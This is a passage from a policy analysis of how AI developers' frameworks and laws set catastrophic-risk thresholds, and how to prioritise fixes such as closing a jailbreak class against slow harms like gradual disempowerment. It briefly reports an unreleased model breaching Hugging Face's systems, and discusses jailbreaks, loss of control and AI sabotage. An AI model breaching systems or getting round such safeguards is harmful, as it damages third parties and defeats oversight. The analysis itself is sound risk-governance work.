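OpenAI first put its Critical threshold for cybersecurity to real use in August 2026. On August 7, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. New monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further evidence had placed the model at the Critical level,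 which no OpenAI model had reached before.

These are expensive steps for a company with strong competitors, and OpenAI took the first of them while the evidence was still preliminary. It also had a reason besides the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI hadn't placed that model at the Critical level, since Astra is the first to be placed there. So even in a domain with good tests, a model can cause harm before it officially reaches the highest threshold.

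OpenAI also has some freedom to interpret its own rule. The framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that are good enough for the Critical level. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra but let other work continue under the new security requirements. This followed the rule only if those requirements were good enough, and OpenAI decided that itself.

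Anthropic's thresholds now commit it to less than they once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It does promise to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

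OpenAI has a milder version of this exception. If another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI publicly admits the change, and it remains more protective than the other company. A hazard's presence on either list strongly suggests that the company takes it seriously, but how much the company protects against it can depend on what competitors do.

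### Running two hazards through OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's list consists of capabilities, and neither gradual disempowerment nor a jailbreak class is one. Applying the five tests to both is still useful because the results show which tests exclude them.

| Test | Gradual disempowerment | Jailbreak class |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes | Passes if the model has dangerous abilities |
| Measurable | Fails | Passes only in part |
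| Severe | Depends on the end state | Depends on the model |
| Net new | Probably passes | Depends on what it unlocks |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes if the loss is permanent | Usually passes |

Gradual disempowerment passes the first test because OpenAI requires only an identifiable causal path, and Kulveit and colleagues describe one. Critics who consider the path unlikely could still agree that it exists.

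The measurement test is the hardest for this risk to pass. A developer can test whether a model could do the work of a tax inspector or a judge. But whether the same model is dangerous could depend on whether a country keeps people in charge of important decisions, so no test of the model alone closely tracks the harm. Tracking it would require indicators that describe the society, such as the share of taxes that comes from wages or how often human overrides take effect.

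Whether the hypothesis meets the severity criterion depends on which version the rater has in mind. It easily passes if it ends in extinction or mass poverty, but probably fails if people stay rich while they lose their influence. OpenAI measures severe harm in deaths, injuries and economic damage, so a permanent loss of self-government might not count.

The net new test is easier. States have always needed human workers, soldiers and officials, and the tools of 2021 couldn't have replaced them. Dictators have often taken away people's influence without AI, which is a good objection to the version where a small elite ends up with all the power, but a much weaker one to the version where the elite loses control too.

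Even a slow harm passes the last test if nothing feasible could remedy it, and the hypothesis is that people eventually can't take their influence back. That claim is the most disputed step in the argument. Someone who thinks people will be able to reverse the process later should conclude that the hazard fails this test, even if they expect people to lose a great deal of influence in the meantime.

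The harm a class of jailbreaks could do depends mostly on the model it works on. A jailbreak that gets a model to help somebody build a biological weapon could lead to severe and immediate harm, but the same prompts would produce embarrassing answers at worst from a model with no dangerous knowledge. Testers can measure how often the prompts work, but they also need to know what the model can do to judge the potential for severe harm.

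The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework dropped persuasion, such as the use of AI to manipulate political views. OpenAI says that the risk doesn't fit its criteria and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It now handles persuasion through rules for users and investigations of misuse. Much the same reasoning could apply to gradual disempowerment, which isn't a Research Category either.

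OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the tracked list to the research list. Its reasons include physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, and the need for classified information to fully study nuclear weapons development. Physical barriers affect how large the risk is, but the need for classified information affects only whether OpenAI can measure it.

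OpenAI does worry about the loss of human influence. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it the company's "core belief" that AI should maximize human empowerment and keep people in control of the future. The closest match in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the Critical threshold for self-improvement, which mentions the danger of losing control of the AI system. But people could keep control of every AI system and still let governments and companies depend too much on AI. The essay proposes a starting point for shared safety standards, so the gap between the company's stated values and its thresholds may narrow.

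### Where frameworks put jailbreaks

Company frameworks treat a jailbreak as a failure of a safeguard. When an OpenAI model reaches the High level, the company compiles a report on how the deployment could cause severe harm and which safeguards would prevent it. OpenAI lists three claims that such a report might make about malicious users:

- **Robustness:** users can't get dangerous help, because the model refuses and jailbreaks don't get around its refusals.
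- **Monitoring:** if the model does help, people or software will stop the user before the harm becomes unacceptable.
- **Trusted access:** the people who can use the model won't try to cause this harm.

A new jailbreak class disproves the first claim but not the other two. How much this matters depends on how much of the protection came from refusals. Refusals might provide nearly all the protection for a model that anyone can use anonymously, but very little for one that only a few vetted laboratories can use.

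Anthropic takes a similar approach. For known chemical and biological weapons, its protections include classifiers, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and continual assessment of the threat. It recommends that every developer make a strong case that its safeguards are hard to circumvent "reliably" and "sustainably" by jailbreaking. The standard for new weapons is higher, in that even a well-funded group should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. A developer can therefore meet the standard for known weapons even if a jailbreak occasionally works, as long as attackers can't count on it and the developer soon fixes it.

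This arrangement suits jailbreaks because it places a mechanism under the harms it could contribute to instead of ranking it beside them. It would also have helped in the dispute over Fable 5, where the first step would have been to ask which threshold the jailbreak threatened. The disadvantage is that these frameworks don't cover a jailbreak if the harm it leads to has no threshold. A technique that makes a chatbot flatter users or confirm their delusions may harm many more people than one that reveals part of a weapon design, but the company has to deal with the first technique under some other policy.

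### What the law covers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control usually refers to AI systems that people can no longer direct or switch off. Gradual disempowerment can happen with AI systems that do exactly as their owners tell them, so it doesn't clearly count as loss of control.

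The code also requires developers to look for other systemic risks, so a diffuse hazard could be added to the list that way. But developers have an incentive not to find new risks, because each one they identify gives them more work. If they find none, they can still cite the four specified risks as evidence that they were thorough. Whether diffuse hazards get added will depend largely on whether regulators challenge developers who never add to the list.

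A specified list of risks can bring back a hazard that a company's own tests have excluded. OpenAI (2026) explained in May that it wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit California law and the EU code. This framework has entries for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a Tracked Category. OpenAI now deals with manipulation in a document about legal requirements, a year after it dropped persuasion from the framework it wrote for itself. The hazard hadn't become easier to measure in that year, but someone outside the company had put it on a list of specified risks.

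*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk more narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, which *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarizes as helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing crimes autonomously, and escaping control.

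The sentence is slightly ambiguous, because the phrase about a single incident comes directly after the property damage and could apply only to that. But the list of things the model has to do depends on the same phrase. If the phrase didn't apply to deaths, any 51 deaths to which a model materially contributed would qualify, whatever the model had done, and the list would limit only property damage. It makes more sense to read the condition as covering both deaths and property damage, which is also the reading in the same summary and in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

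How people count incidents therefore matters legally. Suppose AI agents carry out three cyberattacks, each of which causes $400 million of property damage. None of them comes near the limit if they count as three incidents, but if they count as one campaign, and therefore one incident, the damage is $1.2 billion and exceeds it. The definition has no rule for choosing between these two ways of counting.

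The definition also has a condition about the model's conduct. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang uses a jailbroken model to write ransomware, shuts down a hospital network and causes 60 deaths, the deaths exceed the limit and arise from one incident. But the gang directed the attack itself, so the case seems to fall outside the definition. It would fall inside if an AI agent had run the same attack on its own. The definition has no such condition for weapons, where expert-level help to a human attacker is enough.

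Gradual disempowerment meets neither requirement, because it involves no single incident and can happen without AI systems doing anything on the list. An accumulative collapse might qualify if a cyberattack by an autonomous AI set it off, but the law would then cover only the last event in a long chain.

Other duties depend on the definition. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. According to Mayer Brown (2025), they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. A company that found clear evidence of a slow, diffuse harm wouldn't have to include it. Goodwin also notes that the law focuses on catastrophic risk rather than more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

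These documents define "catastrophic" and similar terms differently, so a reader told that a model poses "no catastrophic risk" needs to know which definition is meant. Under SB 53, a catastrophe can begin at 51 serious injuries or just over $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's "severe harm" begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, a financial threshold at least a hundred times higher than SB 53's. Anthropic gives no figures, and says that it uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with SB 53 in separate documents. In the expert survey, the catastrophic level was more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion of damage.

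### The case for requiring measurement, and the case against

Companies and laws mostly set thresholds or specific duties for hazards where someone can describe the event that would count as the harm and test whether a model makes it more likely. Diffuse hazards meet neither condition, so they get research, a separate policy or nothing.

There are good reasons for this. A company can keep a promise only if it can tell when the promise applies and can act on it. OpenAI can test whether a model finds unknown software flaws and can stop training that model, but it can't test whether a parliament is losing its influence or restore that influence by changing a model. A vague duty to prevent gradual disempowerment would probably add a few pages of reassuring text to every safety report, whereas the response to Astra suggests that a specific duty can do more.

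Short lists also help keep attention on the worst outcomes. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. A company may still address hazards that its thresholds leave out. Anthropic, for example, doesn't intend its policy to be comprehensive, and covers other concerns through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society.

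The main objection is that a test of whether a company can measure a risk gradually becomes a test of whether the risk matters. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi complains that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable harms, and favors treating "unknown unknowns" as a category of threat without first identifying them. Adding that category would be an honest admission that the list is incomplete, much like the final category that Kaplan and Garrick add for everything the analyst has missed. But it is hard to see what level of model ability would trigger a safeguard against a threat nobody has identified. The category could more easily justify a general safety margin, such as a longer wait before each release, than a threshold.

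The expert survey partly supports the objection. Two of the five risks with the highest average severity correspond fairly well to OpenAI's Tracked Categories: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. The other three (competitive dynamics, power centralization and false information) have no threshold there. Yet the experts gave power centralization about the same chance of catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks. Those ratings have many faults, but they give no reason to have detailed rules for weapons and cyberattacks and none for power centralization, a difference that comes from how easy each is to test.

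The problem could grow as company frameworks shape the law. GovAI says these frameworks have served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Companies began with the hazards they could measure, lawmakers borrowed from the companies, and a new company deciding which risks are serious may now consult the law. Each step makes it easier to forget that companies left some hazards off the first list because those hazards were hard to test, not because anyone had judged them small.

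OpenAI's decision to drop its lower levels has a similar effect. The first version of the framework had four levels, from Low to Critical. The second has only High and Critical, because the lower levels played no part in OpenAI's decisions. thezvi replies that the lower levels helped people think about how dangerous different models were. With them, OpenAI could also have listed a poorly understood hazard before anybody knew how to test for its worst form, and raised its level later if needed. Fortune (2025) reports that the 2025 changes split experts, some of whom praised the clearer risk categories.

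Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI suggests one way to cover more hazards while still relying on measurement. It depends partly on how people use AI, specifically whether they rely heavily on AI systems and give them extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects it to matter first inside AI companies and later perhaps in governments. The threshold covers sabotage by an AI system, not gradual disempowerment, but a regulator could address disempowerment with a duty that also depends on how AI is used. For example, a government agency that lets AI make more than a set share of its decisions might have to prove each year that its staff can still do the work without it. This would answer the objection that a developer can't measure or control what happens to a society, because the duty would fall on the agency, which can count its own decisions and choose to delegate fewer of them.

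## Turning estimates into priorities and checking them

Knowing which risk is largest isn't enough to decide which action to take first, whether that is a threshold, legal duty, grant, inspection or software fix, because a large risk may be hard to reduce and a small one easy. According to the National Research Council (2009), science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency made this point in 1990. They expected a ranking of actions to differ from a ranking of risks, because some high-ranking risks would be very expensive to reduce, while some low-ranking ones were "bargains" that the agency could deal with cheaply and reliably.

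Work on AI has the same gap. In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists scored areas of AI reliability and security research for importance and tractability, meaning how much progress researchers could make. Eight areas scored high on importance, but the specialists doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much in them. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* has separate top-ten lists for importance and cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective priorities are basic shared tools, such as assessment protocols and incident response practices, while the most important ones tend to need governments, large partnerships or deep technical research.

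### What an action is worth

The value of an action is the expected harm it removes per unit of cost, over a stated period:

V = (H₀ − H₁) / C

Here H₀ is the expected harm over the period without the action, H₁ is the expected harm with it, and C is the cost. Expected harm is each scenario's probability times its badness, summed over all scenarios.

This makes it possible to compare actions across levels, because the calculation doesn't use the labels. A classifier that blocks a class of jailbreaks stops the same attacks whether they are listed under "jailbreaks", "cyberattacks" or "misuse". Splitting "misuse" into ten entries could change the rank of every risk on the list, but H₀ − H₁ stays the same.

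To use this method, analysts need a common unit of harm and a definite action. "Improve AI governance" is as vague as any broad risk label, and nobody can estimate its effect without knowing who would do what and with how much money.

### When attackers find another way

In the invented model of mass-harm misuse, closing the jailbreak class removes at most 0.08 percentage points of risk a year. If three quarters of the attackers would find another way, the fix removes

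0.08 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.02 percentage points a year

If somebody gets around the fix after only six months, the total is 0.01 percentage points, or a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an apparent case of substitution. A ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert influence operation against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. Status reports that the user later edited with ChatGPT suggested that the operation had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The refusal may still have made the operation slower or less effective, but the reports can't show that.

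Research on ordinary crime is more encouraging. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in just 26% of 574 observations, although many people assume that such projects only move crime elsewhere. Where displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the gain. The 26% is a share of observations, not of criminals who switched, so it can't simply replace the three quarters in the example.

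Switching is also probably easier with AI than with burglary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that attackers increasingly appear to use several models. The jailbreaking costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* differ more than a hundredfold between models, so an attacker blocked by one developer may find a much cheaper target. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though experts took longer to find them in some. The assumption that three quarters of attackers would switch is a guess that could be wrong in either direction. A fix that lasts a year removes 0.04 points if half of them would switch, and 0.004 if 95% would.

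An action that blocks a step with fewer substitutes can be worth more. In the same invented model, the yearly chance of an event involving careless suppliers of dangerous materials is 0.13%. Even if three quarters of attackers could get around better customer checks, the checks would cut that chance by about 0.03 percentage points a year, more than closing the jailbreak class for a year would.

Substitution also means that the value of one action can depend on another, so a priority list that scores each action separately can undervalue both. Closing the jailbreak class alone removes 0.02 percentage points a year. Keeping attackers away from open-weight models, which account for the other 0.12%, would remove 0.03 points if three quarters of those attackers switched too. But if attackers switch only between these two kinds of model and can't carry out attacks without AI, doing both would remove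 the full 0.2 points, four times the sum of the separate effects.

Many organizations score their options and work down the list until the money runs out. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems*, points out that this can fail to produce the best set of actions when their uncertain effects are correlated. For example, two classifiers trained on the same data might miss the same attacks, so the second adds less protection than its individual score indicates. Organizations should therefore compare whole sets of actions they can afford, at least for the few actions that are likely to interact.

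### A quick fix and a slow policy

Compare the fix with a policy of yearly tests of whether government staff can still work without AI. Suppose that there is a 5% chance of gradual disempowerment within thirty years, and that the policy would cut this by one hundredth:

5% × 0.01 = 0.05 percentage points

That is five times the 0.01 points from the six-month jailbreak fix, but whether the policy is a better use of money depends on several other assumptions. The table adds these one at a time and shows the percentage points removed per $1 million, counting a point 100 times if the harm is 100 times as bad. The first row assumes that disempowerment can't reach its end state within five years.

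| Assumption added | Jailbreak fix | Policy | Better use of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only harm within five years counts, each action costs $1 million, and the harms are equally bad | 0.01 | 0 | Fix |
| Harm within thirty years counts | 0.01 | 0.05 | Policy |
| The policy costs $50 million | 0.01 | 0.001 | Fix |
| Disempowerment is 100 times as bad as the attack | 0.01 | 0.1 | Policy |
| The policy has only a 5% chance of working | 0.01 | 0.005 | Fix |

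The answer changes in every row, so it would be almost useless to say only that one action beats the other. It is more helpful to identify the assumption the choice depends on. With the costs and the chance of success in the last row, the policy is better if disempowerment is more than 200 times as bad as an attack that kills at least 1,000 people, a ratio people could disagree about even if they agreed on every probability.

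A developer could also keep renewing the fix. Over thirty years this would remove 0.6 points, far more than the policy, but it would take sixty fixes at $1 million each. The benefit per dollar would be the same as for one fix.

Confidence also matters because a policy can backfire. Annual tests might, for example, reassure officials so much that they delegate more to AI. Suppose the policy and the fix cost the same and address equally bad harms, but there is a 60% chance that the policy lowers the thirty-year risk by 0.05 points and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The policy's expected benefit falls to 0.01 points, no better than the fix. A government with so little confidence in its estimate could try the policy in one agency first, which would cost less and might show whether the staff can still do the work.

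### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Estimating the effect of every possible action takes a lot of work, so some funders choose a problem first and then look for actions. A common way to choose the problem comes from the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection* describes a version that rates a problem on its importance (how much better the world would be if people solved it), its tractability (how solvable it is) and its neglectedness. The value of working on the problem is roughly the product of the three.

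With numbers instead of rough scores, the product is

value per extra dollar = (value of solving 1% of the problem) × (percent solved per 1% more resources) × (percent more resources per extra dollar)

The percentages cancel out and leave value per dollar. If an analyst estimates all three factors consistently, defining the problem more broadly shouldn't change the result, because doing so raises the first factor and lowers one or both of the others.

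The boundary can matter a great deal. Lizka's essay on rough estimates of this kind, *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, describes a trick called the "cause-stuffing pump". It exploits a rule of thumb that most problems differ in tractability by no more than a factor of 100. Suppose a project would vaccinate 100 people. Its supporters redefine the problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone, whom the project can't reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold, neglectedness hardly changes, and the rule of thumb lets tractability fall by only a factor of 100. The project now looks ten times better, although the money goes to the same 100 people.

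The same thing could easily happen with AI risks. For example, a project might train the staff of one tax office to work without AI. The table gives invented scores relative to the narrow description.

| | "Keep one office's skills" | "Prevent gradual disempowerment", using the rule of thumb | "Prevent gradual disempowerment", estimated consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
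| Tractability | 1 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |
| Neglectedness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 1 | 10 | 1 |

This can happen without anyone cheating, because people who care about a broad hazard naturally describe success as solving all of it, including parts that no current project can affect.

The rule of thumb assumes that each doubling of resources solves about the same additional share of a problem. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the counterexample of a pile of trash in a backyard, where each extra dollar removes about the same amount until the trash is gone. Repairing a long list of similar software flaws may be closer to the trash example, in which case it makes more sense to estimate the share of the problem that each dollar solves.

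Another error is to define a problem broadly when estimating its importance and narrowly when estimating its neglectedness. An analyst might treat the whole loss of human influence as the problem but count only researchers who use the phrase "gradual disempowerment" as working on it. Courts, labor unions, election officials and competition authorities also do relevant work. If the researchers spend $10 million a year and these institutions spend $10 billion on such work, leaving the institutions out makes the problem look about a thousand times more neglected than it is. Lizka recommends defining the problem by the kind of work the analyst is counting and lowering the importance estimate to match.

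A boundary can also hide a neglected problem inside a popular one. AI security as a whole may receive plenty of money while hardly anyone studies one dangerous kind of jailbreak. An analyst who suspects this should estimate all three factors separately for that kind of jailbreak.

The three factors also overlap. Wiblin (2016), in *The important neglected tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, warns that neglect can raise all three scores, because a neglected problem remains serious and the most promising approaches to it remain untried. One fact can therefore make up most of the case for prioritizing a problem. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance neglectedness tractability* also reports Michael Dickens's criticism that people sometimes use the method to choose specific interventions when it is meant for choosing broad areas.

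Lizka considers these estimates most useful for fairly narrow problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes. A jailbreak class and gradual disempowerment differ far more in kind and breadth, so it is safer to estimate the effects of specific actions on each. Defining a problem broadly is still useful when it reveals an action that helps with several narrower problems. For example, practicing government work without AI could help during a cyberattack and also limit a gradual loss of skill, so an estimate of its value should include both benefits.

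### Leaving each level to those who can act on it

Some comparisons may not be worth making. A developer's security team can close a jailbreak but can't change tax law, and a finance ministry can do the reverse. If each ranked only the actions open to it, nobody would have to decide how many deaths are equivalent to a loss of influence. Peter Slattery, who worked on the expert survey of AI risks, told MIT Sloan that a key purpose of the survey was to find out "who needs to do what differently". Work on a risk should go to the people best placed to reduce it, who often aren't the people most vulnerable to it.

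The UK already partly divides the work this way, with separate lists of emergencies and slow risks. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also keeps an AI risk register that includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI.

Under such a division, nobody may look at how the levels affect each other. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) addresses this by requiring the officials responsible for each acute risk to provide evidence, at every update, of how chronic risks, including AI, interact with acute events and make them worse. The government has already mapped possible links from AI to cyberattacks and to attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

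But somebody still has to decide how much money each body gets. A foundation that supports both jailbreak research and democratic institutions can't pass that choice to anyone else. If it never compares the two, it will probably repeat last year's budget or split the money evenly, and the partition experiments suggest that the headings will influence how much each gets. Some hazards also don't belong to any one body. Irregular concludes that no single actor can address all of the top priorities in AI security.

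A funder can divide a budget without comparing whole risks. Each body it funds could name the best action it can't afford and the least useful action it already pays for, and estimate how much harm each action would prevent per dollar. If the ministry's best unfunded action is clearly better than the security team's least useful funded one, some money should move to the ministry. With two bodies, the funder has to compare only four actions. Both bodies have a reason to exaggerate, though, so someone with no stake in the result should check their figures.

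This seems the most sensible arrangement for a list with both narrow and broad items. Specialists rank the actions they understand, and only the few actions that could change the budget need the difficult comparison between levels.

### Checks on a finished ranking

Several quick checks can show whether a finished ranking depends on its wording. The most useful is the regrouping test, in which an analyst splits some entries, merges others and ranks the list again. Recalculating from the existing estimates can show how much the order depends on the boundaries between entries. Giving the regrouped list to new raters takes longer, but it also shows whether regrouping changes raters' judgments. If an entry ranks anywhere from 2nd to 9th under reasonable groupings, the published ranking should include that range.

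A ranking of actions should pass a stricter version of this test. Regrouping the risks doesn't change how much harm each action removes, so it shouldn't change the order of the actions. If it does, someone has probably scored the actions by the size of the headings they fall under.

The next check is to remove any category whose parts are also on the list. If a funder divides $10 million equally among five lines, including "cyberattacks" and "ransomware", cyberattacks as a whole get $4 million because the list counts ransomware twice. Removing the "cyberattacks" line leaves four lines, and ransomware gets $2.5 million. Other cyberattacks, such as data theft, then need a line of their own.

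Changing the time horizon is just as easy. The National Risk Register assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, because malicious threats can change quickly. A cyberattack with a 4% chance over two years falls in the register's 1–5% band. If the yearly chance stays the same, the chance over five years is about 10%, in the next band up. Comparing this cyberattack with an accident in the 1–5% band would therefore underrate the cyberattack. Ranking AI risks over one, five and thirty years would show which entries move a long way and need a closer look.

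The analyst can also replace each label with its worst specified scenario and rank the risks again. The UK uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. According to government guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), specifying such a scenario for every risk lets officials assess and compare them consistently. For an unknown pandemic disease, the scenario assumes that half of the population falls ill. For AI risks, the analyst could replace a jailbreak class with an attack that kills 1,000 people, and gradual disempowerment with a world in which most democracies can't take back major decisions by 2050. If the order changes, the original ranking probably depended partly on how many scenarios each label covered.

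Worst-case scenarios can also mislead because they leave out frequent smaller harms, which may account for most of the damage from fraud. Two teams may disagree about what is too unlikely to include, so they need a shared cut-off, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance over the period. According to the guidance, a description can also be too specific for officials to complete the assessment.

The National Research Council suggests ranking risks in two ways, once by overall judgment and once with explicit weights for attributes such as deaths and reversibility. Raters can then examine the entries whose positions differ and revise the ranking. A large difference might come from a badly chosen weight, or from something the raters care about that the formula leaves out.

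The table lists errors that can distort priorities at any stage, from compiling the list to dividing the money.

| Error | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking a category against its own part | One event would count under both entries | Drop one entry, or subtract the part from the category |
| Ranking causes beside harms | One course of events takes up several places | Move the causes into notes under the harms |
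| Letting the number of entries affect the order | The order changes after regrouping | Publish a range of ranks for each entry |
| Treating few incidents as proof of low risk | Slow hazards are all near the bottom | Ask how many records a large hazard would leave |
| Mixing time periods | Fast and slow risks swap places when the horizon changes | Use one period, or publish a ranking for each |
| Comparing levels from different scales | Nobody can convert a "level 3" into deaths or dollars | Restate each item as a scenario with an outcome |
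| Treating the size of a risk as the value of acting on it | Money goes to a heading without a specific action | Estimate the harm removed per dollar |
| Ignoring substitution | A fix gets credit for every attack that used the mechanism | Estimate how many attackers would switch and how long the fix lasts |
| Using different boundaries in one estimate | Importance covers a broad problem, but spending covers only a narrow field | Use the same boundary for every factor |
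| Confusing ease of testing with importance | Every high-priority hazard has a good test | Keep untested hazards on the list and mark the missing evidence |
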